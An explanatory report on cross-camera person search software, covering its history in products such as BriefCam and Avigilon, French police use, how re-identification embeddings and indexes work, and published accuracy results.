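# Cross-camera person search: what it shows about AI-enabled mass surveillance, and how it has been controlled

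## What is cross-camera person search, and what did it replace?

Cross-camera person search uses software to find the same person in footage from several cameras and order the sightings into a route. Police forces run it on seized recordings, and businesses, campuses and cities run it on their own cameras. The software can search without a name. Because it can match clothing, build and other visible features, lawyers disagree about whether the rules for face recognition cover it.

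A search often begins with a single clip. Benchmark Magazine's *Assessment*, a trade-press test of Avigilon Appearance Search, uses the example of an object missing from a storeroom. The investigator skims thumbnails from the storeroom camera until the object disappears, then opens that clip and sees someone removing it. The software has drawn a box around each person, and the investigator clicks on the box to search the time before or after the theft. Within seconds, the screen shows thumbnails of possible matches from other cameras. The investigator plays the clips and stars the correct ones, which marks them on a timeline and gives the algorithm more examples to match against. Played in order, the starred clips can show how the person arrived, where they went and whether they are still on the site. If the person was with someone, the investigator can click on the companion to start a second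 search.

The magazine's testers found that in a busy office, results with three or four stars were usually highly accurate. They published no error count, and an office holds far fewer people than a railway station. The route is also only a likely one, since it consists of the sightings that a human accepted and has gaps wherever there was no camera.

Avigilon's search is a feature of a *video management system*, the software that records, stores and plays back video from a network of cameras. A search that starts from an image of a person, as in the storeroom, is an *appearance search*, which vendors also call similarity search. An *attribute search* starts from a description. If a witness remembers only a woman with dark hair and a red jacket, the operator enters gender, hair colour and clothing colours, picks some cameras and a time window, and uses the first good match to look for more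 footage of her. Both kinds of search depend on an *index*, a stored, searchable set of numbers and labels for everyone the cameras recorded, not only the person being sought.

### A name, a match or an alarm

Public argument about "smart cameras" tends to run together three jobs that software can do with a picture of a person.

Facial recognition identifies somebody whose name the operator already has, or can look up, by comparing faces in the footage with reference photographs. BriefCam, an Israeli video-analysis product that French police began buying in 2015, gained this function in November 2018. Users could load up to 500 outside photographs and search the video for those faces, according to *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three French inspectorates.

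Cross-camera search centres on a different task, finding an unnamed person again. Researchers call this person re-identification, which means deciding whether two images from different cameras show the same person, without needing to know who that person is. The inspectorates describe a violent attack by someone on a scooter. The cameras were too far away to show the attacker's face, but they did show a two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. Over the following days, investigators seized hundreds of hours of the town's footage and loaded it into BriefCam. Nearly ten days after the attack, the software picked out a person in an identical T-shirt, and inquiries in that part of town led to an identification and an arrest. The inspectorates credit the software with making the arrest possible. But it had matched only the T-shirt, and the wearer's name, along with any assurance that the wearer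 was the attacker and not someone else with the same shirt, came from ordinary police work afterwards.

In event detection, the operator defines a situation in advance, such as an abandoned bag, a dense crowd or someone walking the wrong way through a gate, and the software raises an alert when the picture seems to fit. It does not look for a particular person. An April 2023 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, divides the field into "augmented" cameras, which detect abnormal or dangerous behaviour, and biometric techniques, which identify or authenticate an individual. Re-finding fits neither category well, because it singles out and follows one individual but need not establish who they are. The report's chapter on augmented cameras covers the police's wish for software that re-identifies people in recordings, along with lost luggage and crowd counts.

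Real products also combine these jobs. Motorola Solutions, which owns Avigilon, advertises that Appearance Search uses facial characteristics, so it can find the same person after a change of clothes. Motorola Solutions' *Avigilon Appearance Search Technology Integrates with Access Control Manager System* (2018) announced a feature that starts from an access-card holder's record. The operator looks up an employee, watches the clip of that employee's card opening a door, and then uses appearance search to trace the person through the rest of the site. This doesn't require a database of faces, because the name comes from the card record.

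The software can also be used either live or on recordings. In live use, it analyses video as it arrives and alerts someone who can act at once. On recordings, it searches stored video as far back as the *retention period*, the time before deletion, allows. BriefCam sold three versions that roughly match this distinction. Review searches recordings. Respond adds live alerts under rules that the user sets. Research produces statistics and dashboards, and can also retrace a selected individual's route within a given area. Duthe and colleagues report that the French police and gendarmerie had only Review.

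The line between searching recordings and live tracking is less firm than the product names suggest. Staff at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport told the deputies that following one person who has entered a forbidden zone takes 45 minutes of video analysis on average. The recordings they search are very recent, and the person may still be in the terminal. If the search took two minutes instead, it would start to work like live tracking.

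### Watching by hand

Before such software, an investigator with a time and a place could easily call up the right camera. The investigator then had to guess which way the person had gone and search the next camera's recording, repeating the process from camera to camera. According to Benchmark Magazine, success depended on available time and luck, and in many cases operators gave up.

The French inspectorates give figures for how much video investigators collect and how long it takes to watch. After Mohamed Merah's terrorist attacks in 2012, investigators seized 35 terabytes of video. One officer of the anti-terrorist branch, with help from the forensic service, spent a year and a half going through 10,000 hours of it. When a girl named Lina disappeared in September 2023, investigators collected more than 350 hours of footage from 20 cameras. Three investigators watched it for three days,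 and then one person continued for seven weeks. After the riots of June 2023, the gendarmerie collected 246 terabytes of video, or about 26,000 hours, from a single municipality. Playing it without a break would take more than 1,000 days.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The staff time in the Lina case comes to something over 300 working hours, which fits people watching at close to normal speed. In the Merah case, ten thousand hours of video in eighteen months is more than 18 hours a day, so the officer must have skipped parts, played the video fast or left a good share of it to the forensic service. The figure for the riots is the total amount of footage, with no indication of how much of it anyone watched. The inspectorates also chose their cases to show that police cannot do without software, and they concede that an officer can manage the footage by hand in most investigations.

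Even so, the labour of manual review limited how often police searched video. Some BriefCam users told the inspectorates that without the software they would stop using video systematically in less serious cases. This limit worked as a safeguard for the public, though nobody designed it as one, because police traced a person across a town for a murder but not for a stolen bicycle.

The inspectorates also argue that people lose concentration and software does not. They cite research in which a viewer may miss up to 45% of the activity on screen after 12 minutes of continuous watching, and up to 95% after 22 minutes. It would be unwise to rely on these percentages, because the inspectorates took them from the parliamentary report, the deputies got them from a delegation of the interior ministry, and neither document names a study. In the parliamentary report, the figures also describe operators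 monitoring video for incidents, which is a different task from reviewing a recording, where the viewer can pause and knows which crime is being investigated.

Better evidence on that task is thin and mixed. In *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*, a literature review for the UK Home Office, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) found only one experiment that tested whether people get worse at reviewing footage over time. Participants improved over four hours with one ten-minute break. But they were novices still learning what their targets looked like, so the result hardly settles the question, and Hillstrom, Hope and Nee thought a decline plausible because it occurs in jobs such as radar monitoring and luggage screening. There is clearer evidence that people miss more when they watch several screens at once. In experiments with prison footage, viewers caught every target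 event when watching one screen, 84% with four screens and 76% with nine.

The review also found that people are poor at noticing when the man in one clip is not the man in the next, and that they overrate their ability to notice. They also rely heavily on clothes. Viewers looking for five people in a video did much better when their reference photographs showed the outfits worn in it. People following someone from camera to camera could therefore make a wrong match because of a jacket before computers took on the task.

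A police sergeant in Hartford, quoted on BriefCam's website, describes reviewing two hours of video in 13 seconds. The French company Thales told the deputies that a trial of its own software in Reims had cut analysis time by a factor of 30. Both figures come through companies that sell the software, and they leave out other steps in the work. Duthe and colleagues note that BriefCam could need significant time to process a video before anyone could search it, and that users first had to convert recordings in proprietary formats. The software greatly reduces the time people spend watching video, but it reduces the total time from crime to answer by less.

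### From time stamps to deep learning

Digital recorders made video cheaper to store than tape had, but hardly any easier to search. Most systems could find footage only by its time stamp. Scientific American's *Look Sharp* profiles an early exception, the San Francisco company 3VR, whose product assigned numeric values to each face, licence plate or other object in view and saved them for later comparison. A Houston hotel used it to look for guests' lost luggage by colour and shape, and its security director said that investigations that had taken several 16-hour days now took a day or a day and a half. A Connecticut bank used it across 18 branches. An investigator there could start from a fraudulent transaction, get pictures of whoever had stood at the counter, search the other branches' recordings for the same person and set an alert for the next visit. The bank's use of it already included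 most of the functions of later products, including ongoing monitoring for a person as well as searches of past footage.

BriefCam instead made video shorter. Its method grew out of work by the computer scientist Shmuel Peleg and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who published their first paper on it in 2006. The software separates moving figures from the still background and replays many of them together, even if they were filmed at different times. A man who crossed a square at nine and a woman who crossed it at eleven can appear side by side in the condensed clip. Peleg explains in *Video Synopsis* that the clip is shorter because it doesn't keep events in their true order. Pritch, Rav-Acha and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Webcam Synopsis* that the clip can also serve as an index, letting a viewer who spots something go back to that moment in the original video. At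 this stage viewers still had to recognise people themselves, but they spent less time watching video.

Peleg and the entrepreneur Gideon Ben-Zvi founded BriefCam at the end of 2007, according to the company's *How VIDEO SYNOPSIS® for Captured Video Captured Me*, though another page on its site gives 2008. Its reputation owes much to two attacks: Anders Breivik's bombing and shootings in and near Oslo in July 2011, and the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The French inspectorates state as fact that investigators used BriefCam in both cases, but the published evidence is weaker. In The World's *Video software compresses time aids police* (2013), company executives say that the Norwegian authorities used it, and only "suspect" that the American ones did. Digital Trends later reported that the chief executive's office displayed a certificate from Deval Patrick, the former governor of Massachusetts,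 thanking the company for help in identifying the Boston bombers. The certificate makes some use in Boston likely, but does not show how much the software contributed.

The next change was deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples how to sort and compare images instead of following rules written by programmers. An Avigilon flyer with screenshots from June 2016 advertises a "Find this person" command that shows the person's route and last-known location. A later version of the product added the search by hair colour, clothing, gender and age. BriefCam added similar filters over successive releases: adult or child, bag, hat, face mask, direction of travel, and similarity of appearance, the function that found the T-shirt. In 2024 the French inspectorates wrote that most tools of this kind relied on deep learning.

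Search has moved from a specialist's separate computer into ordinary control-room software. Canon bought BriefCam in 2018. In 2025 Milestone, a video management firm also owned by Canon, formally integrated BriefCam's analytics into its business, according to Milestone Systems' *Milestone grows net revenue to EUR 298 million in 2025*.

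## How does the software find the same person on another camera?

A cross-camera search takes seconds because the software does most of the processing beforehand, while the cameras are recording. *System and method for appearance search* (Butt, Chau and colleagues, 2020), an Avigilon patent, gives the fullest public account of that processing. A patent covers several possible versions of a system, so the product on sale may differ in detail, but the order of the steps is standard.

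### From video to tracks

In the first step, detection, software in the camera separates the moving parts of the picture from the still background, draws a box around each one and classifies the contents as a person, a vehicle or something else. This works badly if the camera moves. Duthe and colleagues report that footage from motorised and rotating cameras, which French local authorities increasingly choose, interfered with BriefCam's detection. A neural-network detector can avoid this problem by examining each frame separately.

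Someone who takes 20 seconds to cross the view of a camera running at 25 frames a second appears in 500 boxes, one per frame. Tracking software links these boxes from frame to frame and gives them all the same number. The linked images form a *track*, the series of images of one person during one passage through one camera's view. If the software loses the person behind a parked van, it records the passage as two tracks.

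Analysing all 500 images would take too much computing power, so the software usually analyses only one. In the system that Butt and colleagues describe, the camera keeps the ten images with the highest confidence that the box contains a human. When the person leaves the view, it sends the server the one with the most pixels of the person. A further check can discard a box whose height doesn't fit a human standing at that spot. When confidence is low, for instance because two people overlap, the camera can send a wider crop, and a more powerful network on the server separates them.

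These choices limit what a later search can find. If the chosen image shows a man's back, the index won't include the logo on the front of his shirt. The patent allows for sending a second image, which takes more computing.

### Turning a picture into numbers

Another neural network then converts the chosen image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that similar-looking people get similar lists. Butt and colleagues give 48 numbers as an example, while some research networks use 2,048. No single number has to stand for "red" or "tall". What counts is how close two lists are, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

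cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The first bracket multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The symbol ‖a‖ is the length of list a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. The person in the query has (0.8, 0.6, 0), a track from the car park has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a track from the lobby has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three lists have a length of 1, so the division changes nothing. The car-park track scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. The lobby track scores 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. The software would therefore show the car-park track first.

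Avigilon's patent uses the straight-line distance between the lists instead. For lists of length 1, both measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. In the example, the distances are about 0.28 for the car park and 1.13 for the lobby.

The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to get a network to give one woman nearly the same numbers in morning sun and under a car-park lamp, from the front and from behind, while giving different numbers to another woman in a similar coat. Networks learn the features for this directly from raw images, according to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025).

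That learning is usually supervised, which means it needs pictures already labelled to show who is who across several cameras. Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, used two training objectives together to train a common type of network on 12,936 images of 751 people from Market-1501, a public collection filmed by six cameras.

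One training method is identity classification. The network is given an extra final layer with one output for each of the 751 people in the training set, and it learns to classify which of them a picture shows. To do this across cameras, it must rely on features that remain recognizable when the angle and lighting change. The extra layer is of no use after training, because the software will search for other people, but the embedding that fed it also works for people outside the training set.

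The other objective is the triplet loss, which acts on distances directly. It takes a picture *a* of someone, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, which Fauzan and colleagues set at 0.3. If the two pictures of the same man are 0.9 apart and the stranger's picture is 1.0 away, the gap is only 0.1. The loss is then 0.2, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.3, the loss is zero. The network learns little from easy triplets, so each round of training takes four pictures each of 16 people and picks out the hardest cases, which are the same-person picture that is farthest away and the stranger's picture that is closest.

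Butt and colleagues use a simpler related method, the contrastive loss, which works on pairs of pictures. It penalises the network for placing similar-looking pictures far apart or dissimilar ones close together. They mention training sets with millions of such pairs. In their main version, the network stays fixed once a customer installs it. They also describe an alternative in which the network keeps training on the matches operators select, so the same search could give different results at different sites.

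None of these objectives specifies which features the network should use. It will use a jacket, a haircut, a bag, the width of someone's shoulders or a face if that helps to distinguish the people in the training pictures. Queen Mary University of London, whose spin-off company supplied the technology behind a product called Veritone Tracker, says that re-identification works without "facial imagery features or any other physical characteristics". This is hard to accept because, although a developer can blur or crop out faces, a network trained in the usual way on whole-body pictures can still use body shape.

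BriefCam's method is also not entirely clear. According to Duthe and colleagues, the company's original similarity search analysed pixels and did not use mathematical vectors (embeddings). On BriefCam's blog, Goldmeier (2023) explains in *Appearance Similarity* that similarity matching can use features extracted by a deep neural network, and calls this process "similar to facial recognition". Both accounts can be true if BriefCam changed its method after the initial version, which is the one the inspectorates describe.

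### Why some products add faces

Because people change their clothes, Butt and colleagues allow for a second embedding computed from the face alone, and they also mention ears. The software can use the face embedding by itself or together with the one for the whole body.

Some products use only the face. Intel's *How to Use the POI Re-identification System* is a guide to software for finding a "person of interest". The user uploads one to five photographs, and the software finds the face in each and computes an embedding of 256 numbers. It then compares these embeddings in the same way that appearance search compares embeddings of a jacket. Technically, face recognition differs from appearance search in which part of the picture goes into the network and which examples were used to train it.

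Face recognition needs better pictures than appearance matching does. The person must be near the camera, in decent light and facing it, and street cameras high on a pole often meet none of these conditions. Goldmeier recommends appearance similarity for such cases, and for places where privacy law forbids face recognition. Goldmeier concedes in the same post that filtering by appearance is not specific enough to find a particular person on a university campus, though it can still cut the search time. A system with both kinds of embedding can use the body to trace a person's route on one day and the face to find the same person the following week.

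### What goes into the index

The software stores each embedding with the camera's identity, a time stamp and the position of the box in the frame. It can then delete the cropped image, because these details are enough to crop it from the video again. Butt and colleagues do this to save space. In Intel's SceneScape software, messages from the cameras can already include re-identification embeddings. The software stores them in a vector database, which is designed to find similar lists of numbers quickly.

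Many systems store labels in words alongside the embedding. *Hash-based Appearance Search*, another Avigilon patent document, lists age, gender, hair colour, footwear colour, accessories, and the type, colour and pattern of clothing. An attribute search is a database filter on these labels. If the software labelled a red jacket brown because of the street lighting, a strict search for red will leave it out, whereas a comparison of embeddings might still have ranked it tenth.

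### From a query to a route

When an operator clicks on someone in recorded video, the software looks up the embedding it has already computed. If the operator uploads a photograph, the software computes a new one. In both cases, it then compares that embedding with every other embedding from the chosen period and sorts the tracks by similarity.

*Evolution of ReID* (2025), a survey of the research, defines the task as finding the stored image whose embedding is nearest to that of the query. Some image is always nearest, even if the wanted person never passed a camera. Products therefore hide matches that score below a threshold. Butt and colleagues suggest, as an example, 70% for an ordinary search and 80% for one that runs forwards or backwards from a given moment. These percentages are distances converted to a scale that is easier to read, so a score of 70% does not mean a 70% chance that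 the two pictures show the same person.

If the software compares a query with every stored embedding, it finds all the close ones. For searches covering long periods, Butt and colleagues propose grouping embeddings by a *hash*, a short code that similar embeddings tend to share, and searching only the groups most likely to contain a match. This is faster but can miss a true match. Zilliz, a company that sells vector databases, advertises that methods of this kind can search millions of embeddings in under a second.

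The operator then reviews the pictures. When the operator confirms one, the software adds it to a list and uses its embedding as a new query. A front view of the suspect may retrieve a side view, which may retrieve a back view that looked too different from the front to pass the threshold. The search repeats until the operator has seen enough. If the operator confirms the wrong person, that picture also becomes a query, and the next results will include people who resemble that person. The operator can remove the picture later if they notice the mistake.

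The version that runs in one direction is suited to jobs such as finding a lost child, where the operator searches forwards from the last sighting and each confirmed picture moves the starting time to when it was taken. It also suits finding out who left a bag, where the operator searches backwards.

Products differ in what they add to the finished route. Intel's software groups the hits by track and shows each track's first and last frames, the cameras and zones the person visited, and how long they stayed in each zone. In Avigilon's product, the operator can continue the search from one site to the next, provided both run the same software version, according to Motorola Solutions' *Avigilon Appearance Search Technology* (2021).

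Some systems assemble people's routes without an operator. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a multi-camera tracking application as a reference for developers. It shows people as figures on a map of the building, each with a number that stays the same across all the cameras. The user clicks on a figure to see where it was at any moment. The software has already matched the tracks from different cameras, so it has a route on file for everyone in the building, including any errors where it confused two people.

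### Ruling out impossible matches

Two people in the same uniform may have almost identical embeddings. The software can often tell them apart by the time and place of each sighting, because nobody can be in two places at once or cross a town in ten seconds.

The simplest and most useful rule is that two people visible at the same time can't be the same person. In *Detection Is Not the Finish Line* (2026), a study of tracking people in three dimensions with several cameras, this rule blocked 606 pairs that would have been wrongly matched on appearance alone. A separate rule about how far someone could have walked blocked only 52. Of the 606 pairs, 459 came from a single scene in which altered textures made different people look alike, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere.

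When two cameras' views don't overlap, the software needs to know how long people take to get from one to the other. *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) maps these times for a network of 16 cameras covering a factory and a university campus. Each link between two cameras records the shortest, median and longest time people took to make the trip. Some cameras share part of their view, some stand on either side of a door with under two seconds between them, and others are minutes apart. Given two sightings, the software drops any candidate who reached the second camera before leaving the first, or who took longer than the longest recorded trip.

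The second test is much weaker evidence than the first, because people can walk only so fast but can take any amount of time to reach another camera. Someone who stops for lunch or hides in a stairwell will take longer than anyone in the data, and investigators may well want to find the person who is hiding.

A gentler approach lets time and place move a match up or down the list without removing it. Fauzan and colleagues add a term to the visual score:

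score = cosine similarity + γ × log [P(x | same person) ÷ P(x)]

Here x stands for a particular pair of cameras and a particular time gap. P(x | same person) is how often true matches have that combination, P(x) is how often all pairs of images from different cameras have it, and γ sets how much the term counts. Suppose 5% of true matches consist of a sighting at the gate and another at the entrance a minute later, but only 0.5% of all pairs do. The ratio is 10, so the score goes up. The software divides by P(x) because some gaps are common among all pairs. Without the division, a one-minute gap could raise the score merely because the cameras were busy. Fauzan and colleagues found that a formula with this flaw gained almost nothing from the time stamps.

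They also found that a program can raise its score on the standard Market-1501 test just by pushing all pictures from the query's own camera down the list, because the test never counts matches from that camera. This trick accounted for 2.19 of the 2.30 points that the flawed formula had gained. It would not help an investigator, because a suspect may well walk past the same camera twice. The corrected formula gained 5.62 points with the trick included, and about 3.43 of them came from real information about when people moved. The corrected formula replaced a wrong first-ranked match with a correct one in 4.2% of all searches and did the reverse in 0.1%.

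The benefit was greatest for sightings close together in time, and it shrank as the visual network got better. A table of walking times from one camera network may not fit another, so an operator who wants to use walking times has to collect local data, and collect it again after moving a camera.

### Searching in plain language

Attribute labels limit the operator to search criteria the developer chose. Duthe and colleagues note that users of BriefCam Review could never create their own. Free-text search removes this limit, and it also uses embeddings.

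The method goes back to models such as CLIP and ALIGN, which were trained on very large numbers of captioned pictures. Each model has one network for pictures and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training pulls each picture's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and pushes it away from those of other pictures' captions. After training, "a man in a yellow raincoat pushing a bicycle" and a photograph of such a man have similar embeddings, so cosine similarity can compare a description with a picture as easily as it compares two pictures.

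*Synthetic-to-Real Text-Based Person Anomaly Search via Multi-Model Retrieval Fusion and Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) explains that a system of this type can encode the stored images independently of any query. An operator can therefore search last month's video for something that nobody had thought of when the cameras recorded it, such as a limp, a slogan on a placard or a kind of religious dress. Because searches aren't limited to a fixed list of categories, a developer can't prevent sensitive ones by leaving a category out, and would have to block the words or the results.

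General captions rarely include the small details that tell two pedestrians apart, so researchers adapt these models with material about people. That paper's examples include a method that matches sentences, phrases and single words separately, and another that trains on body regions, attributes and identities.

Commercial tools combine free text with the older labels. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds*, last updated in July 2026, recommends joining detection and tracking records to embeddings from a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. The user can then ask in one sentence for a type of vehicle, a colour and a location. When the search is for a person, ranking results by similarity to a description may miss some of the subject's appearances and include other people's. NVIDIA nevertheless promises that operators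 can enter a physical description and instantly retrieve all of the subject's appearances across a facility.

A large language model can also run the search as an investigator would. The program that Kim and colleagues tested starts from a witness's vague statement, chooses what to ask next, filters 1,273 people by stored attributes and uses a map of walking times to rule out candidates. When the researchers removed its specialised tools, its rate of correct answers fell by up to 49.6 percentage points, so the language model relied heavily on these conventional tools. The witness was also a computer program. Unlike real witnesses, who are often confident but wrong, it always gave correct answers about gender, the colours of upper and lower clothing, and the place and time of a sighting, and it expressed uncertainty about other details of appearance.

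### Indexing everyone in advance

Storing all this costs little, even for a whole city. For example, 500 cameras that each record an average of 200 tracks an hour, day and night, would record 500 × 200 × 24 = 2.4 million tracks a day, or 72 million in 30 days. Each track is one person passing one camera, so a commuter who walks past 20 cameras leaves 20 tracks.

If each embedding has 512 numbers and each number takes two bytes, a track needs 1,024 bytes and the 30-day index takes about 74 gigabytes. The index would take about 7 gigabytes with the 48 numbers in Avigilon's example, and about 295 with the 2,048 that Fauzan and colleagues use. Time stamps and labels add a little more. The 74 gigabytes fit in the memory of one large data-centre graphics processor, which can read more than a terabyte a second. The software can therefore compare a query with every track from the past month in about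 a second or less, without needing a shortcut.

At two megabits a second, a modest rate for a surveillance camera, 30 days of video from 500 cameras would fill about 324 terabytes, more than 4,000 times as much as the index. Disk costs therefore give operators a reason to delete old video but hardly any to delete old embeddings. A year of embeddings would take up about 900 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Without the video, an operator couldn't check a match by eye, but the index would still give a camera, a time and a similarity score for each track.

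A system can do without an index and process video only when somebody requests a search. *Tracer* (2025) describes the naive form of this search, which runs a detector on every camera's frames, computes features for everything it finds, and compares them with the picture in the query. For the imaginary city, a search covering 30 days would require processing 360,000 hours of video. An investigator could search only a few cameras and a few hours, but might choose the wrong ones. To find any person anywhere in the network within seconds, an operator has to compute the embeddings beforehand. Nobody knows in advance whom a future search will be about, so the software has to index everyone who passes the cameras, before police suspect any of them.

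Intel's guide shows this in a working product. A search first checks the faces that users have enrolled. If it finds no match, it checks an "all-detections index", which lets the product find people nobody enrolled.

The French police used BriefCam Review on a smaller scale, to analyse only recordings that investigators had already seized for a particular criminal case. The case limited the places and times covered, but the software still processed every passer-by in those recordings. BriefCam told the inspectorates that the software deleted its face-comparison vectors along with the videos once the work was finished.

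## How often is it right, and what happens when it is wrong?

On the test that researchers use most, the best software now ranks the right person first in about 97 out of 100 searches. On footage from cameras it wasn't trained on, that can drop to about 50. The number of strangers a search of a whole city would return depends mostly on how many people the cameras recorded, so an investigator can't work it out from either figure.

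### How researchers score a search

In a standard test, the model takes a picture of someone, the query, and ranks a gallery of stored pictures by similarity to it. *Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of queries for which the top picture shows the right person. Rank-10 accuracy is the share for which the right person appears anywhere in the top ten.

*Mean average precision*, or mAP, takes account of every picture of the person in the gallery. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, sets out the standard definition. For one query:

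average precision = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) ÷ K

K is the number of correct pictures in the gallery. P₁ is the share of results that are correct from the top of the list down to the first correct picture, P₂ is the share down to the second, and so on. Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of a woman, and the model ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th. The three shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so the average precision is 0.6, even though the search counts as a complete success under rank-1. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

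An investigator who needs one good sighting cares about rank-1. Rebuilding a route requires all the sightings, so a low mAP means gaps in the route or a lot of strangers to sort through.

Market-1501, the usual test, contains 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people. Its six cameras stood outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University, according to *A Re-ranking Method using K-nearest Weighted Fusion for Person Re-identification* (2025). MSMT17 is larger and harder, with 126,441 pictures of 4,101 people, taken by 15 cameras indoors and outdoors, at different times and in different weather.

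*CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its model trained first on 4.18 million unlabelled pictures of pedestrians, then on each test's own training set. It reached a rank-1 of 97.1% and an mAP of 94.6% on Market-1501, and 91.8% and 78.8% on MSMT17. These tests supply pictures already cropped to one person. When the model also had to find the people in full video frames, its mAP was 96.1% on one collection but only 60.8% on another.

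### Cameras the model has not seen

In those results, the training and test pictures showed different people but came from the same cameras. A customer installing a finished product has different cameras from the ones the developer used. *DiffReID* (2026) and *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (Li and Gong, 2026) tested the same kind of model both on the cameras it was trained on and on different ones.

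| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiffReID* | MSMT17 | MSMT17 | 91.2% | 79.0% |
| *DiffReID* | Market-1501 | MSMT17 | 51.5% | 24.6% |
| *DiffReID* | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| *DiffReID* | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | 82.5% | 54.2% |
| Li and Gong | MSMT17 | MSMT17 | 87.7% | 69.7% |
| Li and Gong | Market-1501 | MSMT17 | 53.4% | 24.7% |
| Li and Gong | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 94.7% | 87.5% |
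| Li and Gong | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | 76.8% | 50.9% |

The two studies agree closely. A model trained outside one supermarket loses around 35 to 40 points of rank-1 accuracy when tested on the more varied cameras of MSMT17, and its mAP falls by about two-thirds. A model trained on MSMT17 loses less on the supermarket's cameras, which suggests that varied training pictures help. But when *DiffReID*'s model trained on several collections at once, its mAP on MSMT17 rose only from 24.6% to 26.8%.

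*Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to changes in viewpoint, background and lighting. An installer can reduce them by adapting the model with unlabelled footage from the customer's cameras, if that footage is available in advance.

Li and Gong tried a different remedy, using a small multimodal language model to check the 40 best candidates for each query. The model answered yes or no to whether two pictures showed the same person, with written instructions to consider hair, build, clothes and bags and to ignore background and pose. An older method, which re-sorts results by comparing each picture's nearest neighbours, raised rank-1 on the unfamiliar cameras from 53.4% to 60.6% on its own. Adding the language model raised it to 64.4%, so the two together closed about a third of the gap. The language model first needed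 training on pairs of pedestrians. Without that training, adding it to another re-sorting method lowered rank-1 from 58.5% to 53.2%.

Balasubramanian, who works for a vendor, ran 11 models on nine collections. The most useful figures are for CLIP-ReID, which was trained on MSMT17. Its mAP was 66% on MSMT17, 51% on Market-1501, 39% on blurry footage from an underground station and 16% on a collection from a wide range of everyday scenes. Another model appears to score even lower, at 3%, on a collection it wasn't trained on, but the paper is inconsistent about which collection it was trained on, so this result deserves less weight.

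### Changed clothes and distant views

Standard tests also assume that nobody changes clothes. PRCC, a collection built to test what happens when people do, has pictures of 221 people from three cameras, each person in two outfits. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) says that researchers using such collections score the model separately on pairs of pictures with the same clothes, pairs with different clothes, and a mixture of both.

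Matching is hardest when people have changed clothes. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, explain that differences in clothing largely hide the other visual differences a model could use. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a rank-1 of 90.2% on VC-Clothes, but the pictures in that collection come from a video game. In *QA-ReID* (2026), a model given only ordinary pictures had a rank-1 of 55.0% on PRCC, and adding a map of the person's body parts raised it to 58.2%. On LTCC, where 152 people wear up to 14 outfits each, the same addition raised rank-1 from 34.0% to 37.5%.

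Nir and colleagues train their model on the hardest cases, pairing images of one person in their least similar outfits and contrasting them with images of similar-looking people, so that the model has to learn from body shape and other features that stay the same from day to day. The researchers still describe recognizing people in different clothes as an open problem. An investigator is therefore far more likely to trace someone's route on the afternoon of a crime than to find the same person a week later, unless the software can also use the face.

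Distance lowers accuracy even more. Hambarde, Proença and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, reported in *VReID-XFD*, with footage of 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. An ordinary camera filmed each person walking, and a drone later filmed them outdoors in two different outfits from heights of 5.8 to 120 metres. When the query came from the drone and the gallery from the ground, the winner among the ten teams had a rank-1 of 37.8% and an mAP of 43.9%. In the opposite direction, it had a rank-1 of 69.7% but an mAP of only 35.4%, which means its model usually found one drone sighting of the person but had much more trouble finding the rest.

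Averaged over the teams, mAP for drone queries against the ground gallery fell from 33.2% at low altitude to 17.7% at the greatest heights, where a person is only a few pixels tall. It was only 3.4 points lower when the drone looked straight down instead of at a slant. A street camera on a pole is far lower than 120 metres, so its steep angle is probably less of a problem than how few pixels people take up at the far end of the road.

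### Why the field is harder than the test

In the usual test, every query has a correct answer in the gallery, but police may search for someone who never passed any of the cameras. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) calls this the open-world version of the problem and describes it as more difficult. Rank-1 accuracy doesn't measure how well a model handles it, because the test includes no queries where the right result is to return no one.

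Test galleries are also small. Fauzan and colleagues used a Market-1501 gallery that had 15,913 pictures after they removed junk images. The gallery has about 17 pictures of each person, so roughly one picture in 900 is a correct answer. In the imaginary city with 500 cameras, someone who passed 20 of them in a day would account for one track in 120,000.

French users of BriefCam had trouble with moving cameras and proprietary formats, and ran into limits on how much video they could load. The inspectorates add that any software of this kind will work less well on video recorded at night. Duthe and colleagues also found different versions in use, because nobody had budgeted for regular updates. An officer could therefore be searching with software several years older than the version on sale.

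The tests can also understate how well a real system would work. They usually leave out the times and places of sightings, which a real system can use to narrow the search. An operator can also look past the first result. In the drone competition, the winning model put the right person in its top ten for 75% of drone queries, twice as often as it ranked that person first.

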